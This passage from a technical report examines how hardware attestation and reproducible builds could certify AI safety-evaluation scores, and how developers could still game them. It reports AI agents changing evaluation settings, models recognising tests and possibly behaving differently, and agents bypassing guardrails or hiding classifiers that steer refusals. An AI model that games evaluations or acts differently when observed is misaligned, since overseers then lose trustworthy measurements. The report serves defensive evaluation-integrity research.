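2. The CVM starts and produces a report containing the nonce and a new public key. The developer and the auditor check this report and the GPUs' reports. Then the developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions.
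3. The CVM loads the harness, the questions and each shard into protected memory, hashes them there, and computes the root.
4. The harness asks the 500 questions and counts ten bad answers. It writes a result file containing the 2% score and all the answers, and the CVM hashes the file to get 91d0.
5. The CVM writes a certificate that lists the nonce, the three digests, a hash of the GPUs' reports and the hash of the result. It hashes the certificate with SHA-512, whose output is exactly 64 bytes, and puts that in REPORTDATA. The CPU's attestation key signs the report.

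In symbols, with $n$ for the nonce and $h$ for each hash:

$$\text{REPORTDATA} = \text{SHA-512}(n \,\|\, h_{\text{model}} \,\|\, h_{\text{harness}} \,\|\, h_{\text{data}} \,\|\, h_{\text{GPU}} \,\|\, h_{\text{result}})$$

At 140 GB, the model would need at least two H100s, since even the version that Chantasantitam and colleagues used has only 94 GB of memory. In their evaluations of Llama-3.1-8B, which takes up 15 GB, hashing all the inputs and outputs took 10 to 28 seconds when the test data fitted in memory. At the same rate, hashing the 140 GB model would add between one and a half and four and a half minutes.

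The verifier checks the signature, the CVM's measurements and the GPUs' reports, recomputes REPORTDATA from the certificate, and compares every digest with the agreed one. Different kinds of tampering cause different checks to fail:

| What somebody changes | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| One scoring rule, before the run | The harness digest is 4e6b instead of b204 |
| One weight in shard 17, before the run | The model root is d915 instead of 7c1e |
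| The score in the result file, after the run | The file's hash is no longer 91d0 |
| A digest in the certificate, after signing | The certificate's hash does not match REPORTDATA |
| The hashing software, so that it always outputs the agreed digests | A runtime register does not match its reference value |
| Nothing, but the developer submits an old certificate | The nonce is not e833 |

The CPU's signature is valid in all six cases, so a verifier who checked only the signature would accept them all. If the developer also publishes the list of shard hashes, the auditor can see that shard 17 changed.

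Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried similar tampering on a working system. Their system proves that a guardrail, a filter on an AI agent's messages and actions, ran before a response went out. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced the wrong measurement in all ten trials. Altering the response produced the wrong hash in all 100 trials, and altering a byte of the signed report invalidated the signature in all 100. These trials show that the checks work as designed, but did not test whether an attacker could break the underlying hardware.

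### What to hash, and when

In the example, the CVM hashes the weights after copying them into protected memory. If it hashed them while they were still on disk, the developer, who controls the disk, could let it hash the genuine file and then swap in another before the CVM loads it. Chantasantitam and colleagues avoid this by hashing data only as it enters protected memory.

A dataset too large for memory has to stay on disk, so they hash each record as the CVM reads it. Training software often reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. They instead multiply the records' hashes together, because the order of multiplication does not affect the product:

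$$\text{MSH}(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

Here $d_i$ is record number $i$ and $q$ is a large prime. Including the record's number reveals whether an attacker has rearranged the records on disk. The method works only if the software reads every record exactly once. It also takes longer than measuring data in memory. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, measurement took 75 seconds with the data on disk and 10 seconds with it in memory. A safety test with 500 questions fits in memory and should stay there.

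The weights do not fully determine a model's behaviour. A developer could add a system prompt telling the model to refuse anything doubtful, or make its answers less random, without changing the hash of the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues list the model, tokenizer, test data, score and GPU report as the measurements for an evaluation. Their measurements for training include a configuration, but those for an evaluation have no separate entry for prompts or sampling settings. Those settings would have to be part of the measured CVM image or the task description.

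*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* is more explicit. Its public manifest lists approved hashes for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. The agency running the evaluation signs the manifest and publishes it in a log beforehand, so it can't quietly change the rules afterwards. Ideally, according to the paper, an independent body would keep the manifest, because an agency that both runs the evaluation and defines the correct configuration has a conflict of interest. A developer that controlled the reference values for its own safety test would have the same conflict.

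Quantised copies complicate the model's identity further. The preparation protocol proves that a measured program made the copy from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the copy as "a valid approximation", although their own tests gave slightly different scores at different levels of compression. A dishonest developer could try to train a model that behaves better when compressed than at full precision. Serving exactly the copy that was audited would be safer. Some software also compresses weights while loading them, so the agreed settings need to include the compression setting.

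### When to release the secrets

The weights and questions should stay encrypted until the CPU, the CVM and every GPU have passed verification. Kostal and colleagues treat verification as all-or-nothing, and their format includes a temporary key for delivering secrets into the verified system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a setup in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of attestation checks succeeds.

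Releasing secrets too early mainly damages confidentiality. If the developer sends its weights to an unverified machine, whoever controls that machine can copy them, and a failed check later can't undo that. The certificate can still be accurate even if the weights are stolen. Leaked questions do more harm to the evaluation, because the developer could train a model on them.

### Changes after launch

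A launch measurement describes the CVM as it started. In *CACTEE*, Akkus and Rimac (2026) point out that a CVM's initial report does not reflect packages an administrator later installs or settings they later change. Kostal and colleagues similarly note that a composite result describes the system only at the moment when the verifier's evidence was gathered. They assume that the hardware stays the same afterwards, so the system must block changes such as plugging in a new GPU.

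The runtime registers can reveal changes if the CVM's software records in them every program and setting it loads. A report signed at the end of the run would then include any recorded change, and nobody could remove it. But an unrecorded change, such as an administrator's edit through remote login, wouldn't alter the registers. The CVM's image therefore also has to prevent changes, for instance by disabling logins and making the harness read-only.

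Akkus and Rimac put a small controller program in a separate Intel SGX enclave and make it the CVM's only administrator. The controller's source code defines what it can do to the CVM, so a measurement of the controller covers those actions. They prefer this to runtime registers, which would need new reference values whenever the service's code changed. For a safety evaluation, that extra work seems worthwhile, because an auditor should review the code again when it changes.

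The threat comes from AI agents as well as human administrators. OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), says some of its own agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026. Schnabl and colleagues use the sandbox in their audit protocol to stop code supplied with the model or the audit from interfering with the TEE's own logic or earlier measurements. Any evaluation that lets a model run commands needs such a barrier, and the measured software must include it.

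Jin and colleagues' TEE measures the guardrail at launch, then loads the developer's private agent without measuring it. If the agent can run arbitrary commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. They suggest accepting only prompts and other non-executable material from the developer. That would remove much of the danger, but it would also exclude agents that come with their own code.

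### Certificates for other properties

Proof-of-guardrail certifies one response at a time instead of a score over a whole test. The TEE hashes the user's input and the agent's response together and obtains a signature covering both the hash and the measurement of the guardrail's code. The developer can change the agent without repeating an audit, and a user can still check that the guardrail ran.

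The attestation proves much less about the model. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the attestation covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. The guardrail can also fail. Llama Guard 3, one of the two they tried, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. A developer can study the open-source guardrail and look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the attestation as proof of safety.

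Akkus and Rimac's system, CACTEE, is closer to an attested evaluation. It runs any public program that computes a property of a private dataset, model or piece of software, and certifies the output. The program runs in a container without network access and can read its inputs but not change them. The certificate contains hashes of the program, inputs and outputs, which the controller signs with a key tied to its own attestation. On an AMD CVM with an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, they certified the score of a small open model, SmolLM-135M, on a question-answering benchmark in about 65 minutes.

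CACTEE also certifies facts about the computation, such as where it ran and how much energy it used. These are harder to establish than a hash. The system estimates location partly from how long messages take to reach servers in known places, and a dishonest cloud company could distort those times by routing traffic through other machines. Energy use is also estimated, because a virtual machine cannot read the hardware's power sensors directly. A valid signature shows that the measured software produced these estimates, not that they are accurate.

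## Reproducible builds and signed provenance for the harness

A matching measurement proves that some fixed software ran. But the auditor read source code, and the CVM ran an image that somebody built from it. If the developer built the image and supplied the reference value, the measurement will match that value no matter what the image contains. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, writes that a verifier in this position knows only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

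In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders added malicious code to the company's software updates on the build server, without changing the source repository. A developer who wanted a better safety score could tamper with the harness in the same way more easily, because it may own the build server. The auditor can either rebuild the harness image and compare the two versions, or rely on a signed record from the builder.

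### Rebuilding the image

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets a bit-identical result. The auditor can then calculate the reference value independently. Trask and colleagues point out that not every auditor has to do this. Honest rebuilders all get the same value, so a single published mismatch is enough to expose a substituted image.

Ordinary builds of the same source code are rarely identical, because compilers insert the date or the path of the build folder, and file systems list the same files in different orders. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 deployments of TEE software to see how many could be reproduced. In 88 cases, the source code, the reference to compare the build with, or both were missing. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and reproduced seven measurements from public instructions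 and three more with the developers' help, leaving 91% of the deployments unreproducible.

Many of the causes they found were mundane. Microsoft's CCF framework matched only after its developers revealed the folder path on their build server. Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside Intel SGX, needed Debian 11, although its documentation named Ubuntu 22.04. A packaged version of MongoDB creates a new certificate during every build and includes it in the measurement, so no two builds can match. Google's builds for the Gemini trial have a similar problem because they take private signing keys as inputs.

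Most of the 115 deployments used SGX, so the 91% may not apply to CVMs. Among non-academic projects, four of the 14 on AMD SEV-SNP and none of the three on Intel TDX were reproducible, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference between the technologies. Build tools seemed to matter more. Three of the seven projects that used Bazel, Nix or Yocto, which fix the version of every dependency, were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build system. Teams that choose such tools probably cared about reproducibility already, so the tools may explain only part of the difference. Arko and Asad (2026) add in *Kettle* that Nix fixes a build's inputs, but a compiler can still turn the same inputs into different output.

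Evaluation software for large models is harder to reproduce than most software. Developers usually package it as a Docker container, and the build recipe typically downloads whichever package versions are current that day. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes the standard Docker-based build for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, another kind of TEE, as generally not reproducible, and uses Nix instead. The container also holds NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA libraries, which an auditor can check against the copies NVIDIA published but can't rebuild. Frameworks such as PyTorch may also compile GPU programs while the model is running, after the launch measurement, and may pick the fastest of several versions by timing them on that machine. Compiling these programs in advance and including them in the image would be safer.

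### Trusting the builder's record

Build provenance is a signed record of which source, tools and machine produced a piece of software. An industry framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far others can rely on such a record. SLSA's *Build* page sets out four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
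| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

The record is usually an in-toto statement, an open format that SLSA recommends but doesn't require. The statement pairs the hashes of some files with a claim about them, such as "GitHub built these from this version of the source". Sigstore, a free signing service, can then link the statement's signature to an identity, such as an email address or an automated build job, and enter it in a public log. A project that watches the log can notice if somebody signs software in its name.

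The record is only as trustworthy as the party that runs the build platform. Even L3 mainly protects the platform from its users, not from its owner. If the developer builds the harness on its own servers, the signature adds little to the developer's word. Arko and Asad similarly note that a build record by itself proves only that some system made a statement. Gloria Z describes building on an outside service such as GitHub Actions as a common alternative to full reproducibility. Such a build is more convincing when the developer has no control over the service.

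### Building inside a TEE

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, propose a middle way in which the build itself runs in a TEE:

1. A fresh TEE starts from a public image that contains a small supervising program.
2. The TEE downloads the source code and build instructions, and the supervisor stores their hash.
3. The build runs in a sandbox, so a malicious build script can't alter the stored hash.
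4. The supervisor receives the hash of the finished software and requests an attestation report that covers the image, the source and the finished software.
5. The operator publishes the report in a transparency log.

Nobody has to repeat the build, so it doesn't matter if a second attempt would differ by a timestamp. Hugenroth and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves to build the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible, all without changing any source code. The TEE took about 42 seconds to start, and the builds then took 14% longer than on an ordinary server, or 62% longer with a stricter sandbox. That overhead seems small for a harness that an auditor may build once and use many times.

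An evaluator could chain a build certificate, which ties the source code to the image's measurement, to an evaluation certificate, which ties that measurement to the score. Anyone who could forge attestation reports could forge both certificates, whereas a reproducible build doesn't depend on the chip maker. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build in TEEs from several makers, so that a reader has to trust only one of them.

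Hugenroth and colleagues recommend a reproducible build for the first supervisor image. Arko and Asad have done this for Kettle, their company's build system. Kettle writes an SLSA record inside a CVM and puts the record's hash in REPORTDATA. It doesn't yet have the inner sandbox, so a hostile build script might interfere with the record. *Dstack* (2025), a framework for confidential containers, also proposes building inside the TEE, on the grounds that reproducible builds often need specialised tools and scripts.

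### What to pin

A reproducible image is useful only if it contains everything that affects the score. Gloria Z calls this measurement completeness and thinks gaps in it are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. The open-source harnesses Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, give an idea of how much the image has to include.

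| Item | What to fix | How it can change a score |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and tasks | The exact version of the code | Test definitions change between versions |
| Dependencies | Every package, by hash | A new inference engine may handle prompts differently |
| GPU libraries | The CUDA libraries and the driver | Different routines round numbers differently |
| Prompts | The wording, and any worked examples and their order | Examples show the model what kind of answer to give |
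| Chat template | The template, and whether the harness applies it | lm-evaluation-harness leaves it off by default, and a chat model may behave differently without it |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, maximum answer length and random seed | A short limit can cut off an answer before the harmful part |
| Scorer | The code and the patterns it looks for | A loose pattern counts more answers as refusals |
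| Judge model | The weights, prompt and settings of any model that grades answers | Inspect's standard grader uses the tested model itself unless the user names another |
| Environment variables and command-line options | All of them | They can override many of the other settings |

The chat template is the text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. The judge is harder to pin than the rest if it runs on an outside service, because the CVM can record the name of the requested model but can't hash its weights. Running the judge inside the TEE would solve this but use more GPU memory.

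Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Inspect accepts many of its command-line options this way, including INSPECT_EVAL_SYSTEM_MESSAGE, which puts an extra instruction before the test prompts. Suppose the CVM in the worked example, with the same invented digests, accepts environment variables from the host at launch without measuring them. The developer uses this variable to tell the model to refuse anything that might be harmful.

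| | No extra instruction | Extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model digest | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Harness digest | b204 | b204 |
| Data digest | 5fa9 | 5fa9 |
| CVM measurements | Match | Match |
| Bad answers out of 500 | 30 | 10 |
| Certified score | 6% | 2% |

The certificate is genuine, and the run did produce the 2% score. Inspect logs its exchanges with the model, so an auditor could find the instruction in the full log, but not from the score and digests alone.

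One remedy is for the measured start-up software to discard every variable that isn't on a fixed list, and for the harness to write its final settings into the certificate after applying any overrides. Having Linux hash files as programs open them wouldn't be enough, because a variable doesn't have to come from a file. Gloria Z describes another approach, by the company Tinfoil, in which the CVM's measured command line commits to a configuration file and the first program to run enforces its settings.

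### The WhatsApp review

The security firm Trail of Bits found the same kind of gap in a system that Meta was about to launch. WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises users' messages with an AI model inside AMD CVMs and NVIDIA GPUs, so that Meta can't read them. Trail of Bits' 12-week review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the issues.

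The system loaded environment variables from configuration files after the measurement. An insider at Meta could have set LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes Linux load an extra library into a program as it starts. The insider's code would then have run inside the TEE while the attestation still passed. Meta now restricts the characters that variables can contain and checks for dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD.

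The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious host could have used them to invent a device with permission to read and write the CVM's memory. Meta wrote a custom bootloader that checks the tables, so tampering now changes the measurement.

The other two problems concerned how WhatsApp's app checked the report. The app relied on the security patch level supplied by the firmware itself, when it should have used the level in AMD's signed certificate. The reports also contained no nonce from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have replayed its report indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems.

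Trail of Bits was mainly looking for ways to read private messages, but the first two flaws would be just as serious in an evaluation, where an extra library could replace the scoring function and a fake device could change the count of bad answers in memory. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It did not fix eight minor ones and explained why. Outsiders still could not fully reproduce the CVM images.

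NCC Group's separate review of WhatsApp's summaries (2025) covered public proofs for the model's prompts as well as for the TEE images. Meta was thus already treating prompts as something outsiders should be able to check, and developers of an evaluation harness could do the same.

### Signed model files

Signatures can also cover the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in an in-toto statement and signs the statement, either through Sigstore or with the developer's own key. Anyone who receives the files can check that they match what the developer signed.

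The signature identifies who signed the files but not which files an evaluation used, so the CVM still has to compare its own hashes of the weights with the signed list. The tool also lets a signer leave files out, so an auditor should check that the list includes the tokenizer's files, where many models keep their chat template.

A developer could instead design its own way of hashing the model, perhaps to hide the architecture. Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme could give two very different models the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function. For instance, if the scheme ignored the order of the weights, a developer could rearrange them into a different model with the same hash.

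### Identical software, different scores

A reproducible build guarantees the same software, but that software can still produce a different score each time it runs. The most obvious reason is that models pick their words with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request in one run and give a harmful answer in the next. Fixing the random seed removes much of this variation.

The rest comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the total. In bfloat16, a format that many models use for their weights, there is no number between 256 and 258, and 257 rounds down to 256. Therefore

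$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 \quad\text{but}\quad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

GPUs usually add with more precision than this, but they still round. The order of the additions can depend on how many prompts the server processes together. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

For a score of 2% on 500 questions, one can estimate how much this matters. If the model answers each question independently, the number of bad answers varies from run to run with a standard deviation of at most

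$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 3.1$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. Schnabl and colleagues' three scores for one model, from 1.7% to 2.4%, fit comfortably within that range.

An auditor who repeats a certified run should expect the digests of the model, harness and data to match, but not the digest of the result. The two scores should agree within a margin that the parties set beforehand. Fixed batch sizes and deterministic GPU routines would allow a narrower margin, but would usually slow the run.

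### Secret code

An auditor must be able to read the source code to rebuild or review it. Developers often treat the code that runs their models as a trade secret, and an evaluator may want to hide part of its scoring method.

Trask and colleagues propose allow-listed redaction. They argue that any secret program can be broken down into smaller functions until those functions are too elementary to reveal anything. For example, a developer's secret design might be a particular sequence of additions and multiplications from PyTorch, which is public. The developer can black out that sequence and show the rest. A tool called syft-restrict, running inside the TEE, checks that the hidden part calls only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data over the network. The evaluator sees the redacted code and the tool's attestation, then decides whether to approve the run. An evaluator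 can hide scoring code from the developer in the same way.

Restricting the hidden code to approved arithmetic functions protects the test questions well, because such code has no obvious way to send them anywhere. It does much less to protect the integrity of the score. A neural network is made of additions and multiplications, so the hidden code could use only approved functions and still include a small classifier that recognises test questions and steers the model towards refusing them. The method also requires the developer to write its code with approved functions, and in the Gemini trial some of Google's proprietary code could not meet that condition.

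Imamura proposes keeping the source code secret and having a public auditing program inspect it inside a TEE. The program publishes its verdict with a hash of the code, and an attestable build of the same code then links the verdict to the image that runs. The auditor has to trust the inspection tools, and the verdict doesn't cover libraries that the audited code loads from elsewhere at run time.

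Imamura's prototype checks a Python script for syntax errors and runs Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes, inside Intel SGX. Bandit could catch a careless use of passwords, but probably not a classifier hidden in the arithmetic. Imamura also suggests having an AI model review the code, which would need a GPU with confidential computing. An AI reviewer might be better at spotting code that treats test questions differently, but the prototype does not include one.

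## What a valid certificate would leave unproved

If the hardware is sound, the auditor has rebuilt the harness from source, and every hash matches, the certificate proves that a particular run took place and produced a particular score. An outsider still doesn't know how many other runs the developer made, whether customers get the same model, what influenced the score from outside the TEE, or whether the test was any good.

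### The best of twenty runs

Take a model that gives a prohibited answer to each of 500 test questions with a chance of 10%, independently of the others. The standard error, which is the typical distance between one run's score and the true 10%, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{500}} \approx 0.0134$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. If the developer runs the harness 20 times, the lowest score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate:

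$$10\% - 1.87 \times 1.34\% \approx 7.5\%$$

The developer can publish that run without disclosing the other 19. The run's certificate is genuine and contains the same model, harness and data digests as the others. By the same approximation, the best score would be 8.4% with five runs and 6.6% with 100.

Real models probably vary less than this, because they always fail some questions and never fail others. If a model always fails 40 questions, fails another 20 half the time and never fails the remaining 440, its average failure rate is still 10%, but the lowest of 20 runs is about 9.2%. Fixing the random seed doesn't stop a developer from selecting a low result if the developer can choose the seed.

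A developer gains more by trying different versions of a model than by resubmitting the same one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. To measure the benefit of repeated entries, they submitted one model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The margins of error overlap, so the gap is consistent with luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclose this and it doesn't affect the arithmetic. Certificates would stop a developer from attributing one version's score to another, since each version has its own hash, but they wouldn't show how many versions the developer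 had tried.

The best remedy is to register each run before it starts. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes such a protocol for checking AI research agents. Registration fixes the model, tools, budgets, stopping rule and statistical analysis in advance, and every audit that starts uses up part of a preset error budget, even if it never finishes. A safety evaluation also needs to count unfinished runs, because whoever controls the host can switch off the machine. For example, the developer and auditor might agree on three runs in advance, publish the average, and report any run that stopped early.

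Registration also makes practice runs less useful, because the registered run is a new draw and a lucky practice score doesn't carry over to it. This works only if the developer can't practise on the real questions and the auditor picks the random seed after registration, since the developer could otherwise try seeds in practice runs until it found a favourable one.

*STAR* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) hides the data from researchers for a similar reason: anyone who holds it can run tests privately and report only the good results. Several servers each hold part of the key needed to decrypt a result and record every decryption in a public log. An auditor could likewise release the key to the test questions only to a registered run. STAR relies on the data's owner not colluding with the researchers, so the evaluator would have to be independent of the developer.

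The TEE can't reliably count its runs by itself. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) explains that confidential virtual machines (CVMs) have no built-in counter that can only go up, so a host could restore an old copy of the disk, and the old count with it. Their system keeps the count with a trusted outside service, which checks the CVM's attestation first. Each update takes at most a fraction of a second, which hardly matters for an evaluation. Even a reliable counter isn't enough if the host can start two copies of the same program, a problem that *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) describes for Intel's older TEEs. The outside service would have to issue each number to only one run.

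The audit protocol by Schnabl and colleagues already publishes a report when the TEE starts, before the model arrives. If the auditor waited for that report to appear in the public log before sending the questions, an abandoned run would leave a log entry with no result.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, though its own main experiments were preregistered. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks evaluators to commit to a reporting plan and log any departures from it.

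### The model that customers get

A customer who reaches a model through an ordinary online service sees only its answers and can't hash its weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outsiders could detect a substituted model from its text alone. Classifiers trained to distinguish full models from compressed copies were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of the outputs also failed when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the compressed copy. A dishonest provider could also recognise known test questions and send them to the genuine model.

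Attested serving, in which a TEE checks the model's hash before answering users, is a much stronger remedy, but it protects only users who verify the attestation report. Gloria Z points out that a machine's owner could start a second CVM with a different model beside the attested one, and neither CVM could detect the other. The developer could then send users who check to the certified model and everyone else to a cheaper or less cautious one. Few people will check by hand, so the app has to do it automatically and block the connection if the check fails. Providers also have to offer attestation, which Cai and colleagues consider the main obstacle.

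Even the right weights don't guarantee the behaviour the auditor tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights, so a hash of the weights couldn't distinguish them. Fable, the public version, has extra classifiers that look for requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When one of them triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The programming interface (API) doesn't make this switch by default. Mythos, which only selected partners can use, comes without the relevant safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the same arrangement for a later release.

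This has already complicated independent testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable, Opus answered about 8% of the tasks, and the firm included those answers in Fable's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted refusals as failures.

A model's safety also depends on its system prompt. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did, and largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. A certified score obtained with that prompt would poorly predict how the same weights behave in another company's product.

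*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 401 questions about bias and safety through both ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Accuracy differed by two to three points between them, and turning on web search reduced it by up to eight points. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to harmful requests.

Scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work into steps, can have larger effects. Gringras tested six models and found that two common scaffolds changed average measured safety by less than two points. A third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, reduced it by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An auditor therefore can't test the bare model and apply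 a standard correction.

The certificate should cover the whole product, including the system prompt, filters, tools and any substitute models, and the attested service should run exactly that combination. Companies can change a prompt far more easily than retrain a model, so certificates would go out of date quickly. A short registered test after each change might be a workable compromise, though it wouldn't cover prompts that customers write themselves.

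### Parts of the test outside the TEE

The judge model that grades the answers may run on an outside service, where the CVM can't hash its weights. If the developer of the tested model also supplies the judge, the developer could change the grading without modifying the harness.

An honest judge can also be wrong. If 50 of 500 answers are bad and the judge misses one in five of them, the certified score is 8% instead of 10%. Repeating the run won't reveal the error, because the judge tends to miss the same kinds of answer each time. The scoring method can matter even more. Gringras used a model to judge open-ended answers and calculated that a keyword rule for spotting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

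Running the judge inside the TEE prevents substitution, but the judge can still make mistakes. The certificate could include a hash of all the answers, so that an independent grader could mark the same answers again and look for mistakes. Human graders, whom Trask and colleagues relied on in the Gemini trial, could sign their marks together with the hash, so that nobody could later attach the marks to a different set of answers.

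Agent evaluations have more parts outside the boundary. An agent may take hundreds of steps using a command line, a browser or other programs, which often run in a separate sandbox. If that sandbox is on an ordinary machine under the developer's control, the developer can change what the agent sees. For example, in a test of whether a model can break into a computer, where failure counts as the safe result, the developer could make a successful attack appear to time out. The certificate would then accurately record that the agent reported a failure.

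The sandbox could run in a second CVM, and the certificate could include that CVM's attestation report. That would work for a simulated office network or a set of practice targets. Live websites are harder because nobody can measure them in advance. Saved copies can be hashed, but they can't respond to everything an agent might try. If a test needs the real internet, the harness can log every request and reply so that an auditor can at least examine the traffic.

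### Valid scores from poor tests

A developer and an auditor can agree on a harness that is too easy, and the certificate will still identify it accurately. Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions and found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points. One model scored 90% on a bias test with answer options and 99% without them. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole procedure, not a change in the model. Either score could have a valid certificate, and a developer would prefer to publish the higher one.

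Weak prompting causes a similar problem in tests of dangerous abilities, because a model may fail a task that it could do with better instructions. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *EvalDetectBench*, where a fixed set of questions underestimated some models' ability to tell tests from real use, compared with questions chosen for each model. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should therefore try several prompting methods and report the most worrying result. This is also a best-of-many score, but it errs on the side of caution, and the evaluator can register the methods beforehand.

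Li and colleagues' main results point to a harder problem, which is that models can tell evaluations from real use better than chance. They gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

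Some evaluators have stopped trusting their results because models can recognise tests, though a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. Anthropic said it withheld full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested and Anthropic didn't think its behaviour was representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess another model's alignment for much the same reason. Anthropic also found significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, and the model didn't always put that awareness into words.

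The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers altered its internal signals of being tested. But Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Both findings could be right if what a model writes doesn't reliably show what it has recognised.

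Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations. Since the weights are inside the TEE, a harness could also repeat the test with the model's internal signals of test recognition suppressed, and certify both scores. A large gap between the scores would be a reason to distrust the ordinary one, although customers don't use the altered model. Tests for agents are harder to make realistic because everything must stay inside the TEE, and an agent that finds only saved web pages and a simulated network has more reason to suspect a test.

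## Trials with public models

Four projects have tested parts of an attested evaluation without using real secrets. Three ran models that anyone can download, and the fourth describes its system without naming a model. The lack of real secrets made the trials easy to arrange, since a leak would have harmed nobody, but it also left participants with little reason to steal a secret or fake a score.

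| Trial | Protected hardware | Model | What ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP and an H100, on Microsoft Azure | GPT-2 | A test on five rows of biology data |
| Attestable Audits (2025) | Amazon Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil (2026) | Eight H200 GPUs | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Tools that read the model's internal activity |
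| ManaTEE, from TikTok | Intel TDX or AMD SEV, with no mention of a GPU | Not named | lm-evaluation-harness |

### GPT-2 and five rows of biology

OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, open-source software that lets people run computations on data they can't see. In 2024 it organised an evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, later renamed the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as, to their knowledge, the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation between two organisations. NVIDIA's GPU enclaves were still in public beta at the time.

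GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models. Five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology problems, stood in for AISI's private tests. Each organisation ran a server that held its real asset and a fabricated copy in the same format. The evaluation then went as follows:

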